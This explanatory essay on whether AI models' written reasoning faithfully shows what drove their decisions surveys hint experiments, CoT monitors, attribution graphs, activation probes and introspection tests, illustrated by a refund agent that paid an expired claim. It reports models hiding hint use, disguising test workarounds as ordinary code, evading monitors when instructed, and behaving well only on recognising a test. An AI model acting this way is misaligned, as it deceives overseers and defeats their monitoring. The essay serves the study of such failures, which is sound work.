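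Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Nothing suggested to the refund agent that the policy page was unreliable, so it might not have mentioned the page even if the page caused its decision.

Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question is reversed. At least one justification must be wrong, and the real cause of both answers may be a tendency to say "yes". Reasoning models were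 more faithful than the others, but not entirely.

### Leaving something out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A model combines many influences, and a readable text has to leave some out. The hint test marked at least 80% of the reasoning from their three small models as unfaithful, so they applied two other tests to the same reasoning.

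Two tests check whether a model relies on its written reasoning. The first replaces the whole text with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. The second trains the model further to unlearn a single reasoning step. If the model then changes the answer it gives without any written reasoning, the step reflected something it relied on. With Llama-3.2-3B, the unlearning test found at least one such step in half or more of the cases it could examine. This standard is lenient, because a text with one relevant step and nine irrelevant ones would pass.

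Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated how likely a model was to mention the hint at least once in several attempts. With the professor's hint, one model reached almost 90% in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or was a visual mark. Zaman and Srivastava regard the increase for the professor's hint as evidence of incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). An investigator usually has a record of only one run, and most such records would omit the hint.

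Their better argument is that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. Let P(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question x followed by reasoning c. If xₕ is the question with the hint and cₕ is the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, then

- the total effect of the hint is P(xₕ, cₕ) − P(x, c);
- the effect that passes through the reasoning is P(x, cₕ) − P(x, c).

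The second line removes the hint but keeps the text the model wrote after seeing it. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the hint's effect could pass through reasoning that never mentioned it. The shop could run a similar test by replacing the 60-day page with the current one while leaving "within the window" in the agent's history. If the agent still paid, its own words would be enough to preserve the old page's effect. The shop could also keep the old page and remove those words to see whether they were needed.

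*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes the same distinction for individual steps, scoring separately whether each step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient to produce it. It also cites an experiment in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer somewhere between 70% and 85% of the way through the reasoning. The last part of long reasoning may therefore be the least useful for finding a cause, even though it often contains the neatest summary.

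### Hard tasks leave more evidence

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares written reasoning to a scratchpad, which a model needs only for work it cannot do internally. A model can take in a professor's suggestion, for example, without writing anything down. But if a task needs the scratchpad, some trace of the work has to appear there.

METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and 131 clues to the answers. One of the harder clues gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured whether each model could work out the clue without writing out its reasoning.

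In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the written reasoning might have omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue. The written reasoning was less reliable about where the answer came from. METR illustrates the difference with a model whose reasoning describes seeing a sum in a dream and then works through it correctly. A reader can check the calculation even though the stated source is false.

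METR also gave o3 the problems and the models' reasoning, but not the clues, and asked it to decide whether the model had used a clue in each run. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if clue use were rare. For example, only about a fifth would be correct if one run in a hundred used a clue. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

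*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) compared simple and complex hints on 11 newer models. With simple hints, every model silently switched to the hinted answer more often than it chose that answer without a hint, by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. Some models may have been unable or unwilling to do the calculation, so this does not prove that a difficult task makes a model more open.

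Dhoot also measured how much each model needed written reasoning, as

need = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately.

Most of the models needed to write out their reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A safety argument based on one model's need to write may therefore fail for its successor. Somewhat reassuringly, no model left its use of a hint out of its written reasoning in more than 30% of cases on any of these tasks, even when it could have worked out the hint without writing. Dhoot warns that models could stop disclosing their use of hints if developers trained them against a monitor.

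Comparing 40 days with 60 is easy for any current model, so a model can write or omit reasoning like "within the window" without affecting its decision. If the agent had to reconcile three partial refunds with a policy that changed between them, an investigator could probably learn more from its written reasoning.

### How readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a monitoring model read part or all of a run and answered a question about it. The question might be whether a planted hint had changed the answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the model had cheated on a coding task. The score combines two rates:

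score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of other cases correctly cleared).

A monitor that flagged every run would catch every real case but still score zero.

When given only the reasoning, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of this to Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, except in tests that included a patient's opinion in a health question and tests that gave the model opportunities for destructive actions. In these tests, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that information. The hint test was designed to find this kind of failure.

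The models' wording was also a problem. When a coding task was impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more often described its own as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not consider this proof that Astra deliberately disguised its workarounds.

When given only the models' actions and final answers, the monitor did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra cited the patient's opinion more often in its answers to the health questions. But when given everything, the monitor generally did worse on Astra. This gives testers a reason to compare the reasoning with the final answer rather than assume that the reasoning is more revealing.

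Models can also conceal their reasoning deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on written reasoning.

Design changes could make this more urgent. Astra reportedly uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing each word (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer reason in text people can read. METR's argument depends on models needing the scratchpad, and such designs could reduce that need.

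### Keeping a record of the activations

At each token, every layer of a language model updates a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which later layers use as input. An engineer could record the model's internal state by saving this list after every layer.

Saving the activations would take a lot of storage. For every token, each of Llama-3.1-70B's 80 layers produces a list of 8,192 numbers, which comes to 1.3 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. The model call in the refund run read 2,140 tokens and wrote 46, so its activations would take up about 2.9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 10 kilobytes for the text.

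The shop would not have to store the activations. An engineer could recompute them later, apart from small rounding differences, by passing the recorded text through the same model. This requires the exact text, including any hidden reasoning, and the exact version of the weights. A shop that rents a model from a provider usually has no access to the weights and may receive only a summary of the reasoning.

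The numbers also have no labels. A common way to interpret them is to train a probe, like those that located faulty steps in failed runs. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin on models that had received hints. A probe of the activations before the model had written any reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model did after reading all the reasoning, so the activations contained early signs of what the model would do. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than the language model. But a probe can find information that the model isn't using. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes.

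### Tracing a computation with attribution graphs

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular words. The method produces an *attribution graph*:

1. Researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It is built from *features*, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6.
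2. They run a prompt and record which features become active.
3. They calculate how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features.
5. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

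When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel processes. One estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

This explanation would pass most other checks, because the answer is correct, the method is valid and nothing in the transcript contradicts it. The model had presumably learned to add and to describe addition from different patterns in its training data, so there was no reason for the two to match. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, those steps might have produced the answer.

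In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote a value of about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's suggestion. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to get the cosine, although its written reasoning started with the cosine and derived the answer from it.

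A graph like this could show whether the agent's payment request depended on the number 60, on the words "within the window" or on neither. Finding out would take a lot of work, because each graph explains one token of output and the refund agent's prompt was long. The substitute is also only an approximation of the network, and it does not explain why the model attends to one passage over another. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

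### Words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model has in mind, in the sense that it is ready to put them into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer tends to affect the words the model produces then or later. For layer ℓ, they calculate

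J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's output at the same or a later token. They average over 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects a general readiness to use a word and not its role in one sentence. To read a particular activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which turns the result into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words serve as a rough description of the activation.

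When asked to count to five and introspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. The lens found "halfway" and "done" in the model's activations, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In other cases, the lens found signs that the model had noticed a bug in some code or suspected that search results contained planted instructions.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses these representations. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens detected words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, a cause that its actions and written reasoning might not have revealed.

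In the refund run, a word like "expired" might appear in the lens as the agent read the old page, even though the agent never wrote that the page was out of date. The shop would then know that the model had registered the problem and paid anyway. If no such word appeared, the shop could conclude much less, because the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and it can't read most of the model's processing. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately.

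Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of projection to every token of a model's written reasoning in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Their system, VERITAS, tracks how concepts arise, move between layers and reach the text, and trains a classifier on these patterns to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that it generalises to other datasets and models. Such a classifier needs examples labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so any flaw in the test used to label them could carry over to the classifier.

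### Can a model report its own internal state?

It would be much easier to ask the model why it made a decision. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, including details such as the second character of the response. A model predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that others cannot learn from their past behaviour. But predicting a response is different from explaining it, so this result does not show that models can explain their decisions.

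In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested a model's reports about its internal states by changing those states. He recorded the model's activations when it read "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said it detected one, named the right concept and noticed the injection before using the word.

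| Test of Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | About 20% success |
| Nothing injected | 0 false reports in 100 trials |
| Model invited to discuss a concept whether or not it detected one | 18% detection in 50 trials |
| Model asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness |

The injection did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it was not just making the model more agreeable. The 18% result also counts against the idea that the model reported an injection only because doing so let it talk about the concept. But the 20% comes from the layer and strength that worked best, and the last row suggests that the model rarely detects an injection unless it is told what to look for.

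Even a successful report can include invented detail. After Lindsey injected "constellations", the model once claimed to sense Orion and the Big Dipper. The test supports only the mention of constellations. When he injected random patterns at a higher strength, the model noticed something in 9 of 100 trials but named words with no discernible connection to the pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 paper that uses a similar prompt, therefore scores whether a model detects an injection separately from whether it identifies the concept.

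Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report of its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must run inside the network rather than through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. He has only indirect evidence that models meet the last condition. If an agent explains a refund by reading its own trace, the explanation fails the third condition even if it is accurate, because an outsider could read the same trace.

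Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent whether it meant to do something. He placed the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident when asked. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state, which a transcript does not contain. This also shows that a report can depend on a real internal state and still mislead, since Lindsey had put the intention there himself.

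Training may improve such reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of explanations of what a model's features represent, how its activations affect one another and which input words influenced an output. A model trained on explanations of itself generally did better than a different model trained on the same explanations, even when the other model was much more capable. An agent trained this way might be able to report whether the policy page influenced its decision. But it would also learn any errors in the interpretability methods, so someone would still need to check some of its answers by changing the page.

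### What each layer of the record can establish

For the question of why the agent paid, the shop could draw on three kinds of record:

| Layer | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and inputs | The agent received the 60-day page before it paid, and no input mentioned a fault | Whether the page affected the payment |
| Written reasoning | The agent wrote that the order qualified before it paid. On harder tasks, the text can also show work that the model could not have done silently | Influences the text omits, and whether the agent needed the text at all |
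| Activations | Some of the information the model held when it requested the payment | Whether the model used that information, and what the uninterpreted activations were doing |

The shop could get evidence about whether each layer affected the decision by changing that layer and rerunning the decision. It could swap the policy page, edit the words "within the window", or suppress the internal representation of the 60-day limit. The first two changes need only a safe test copy of the agent. The third needs the model's weights and someone who can find the right representation, so most organisations would depend on the company that made the model.
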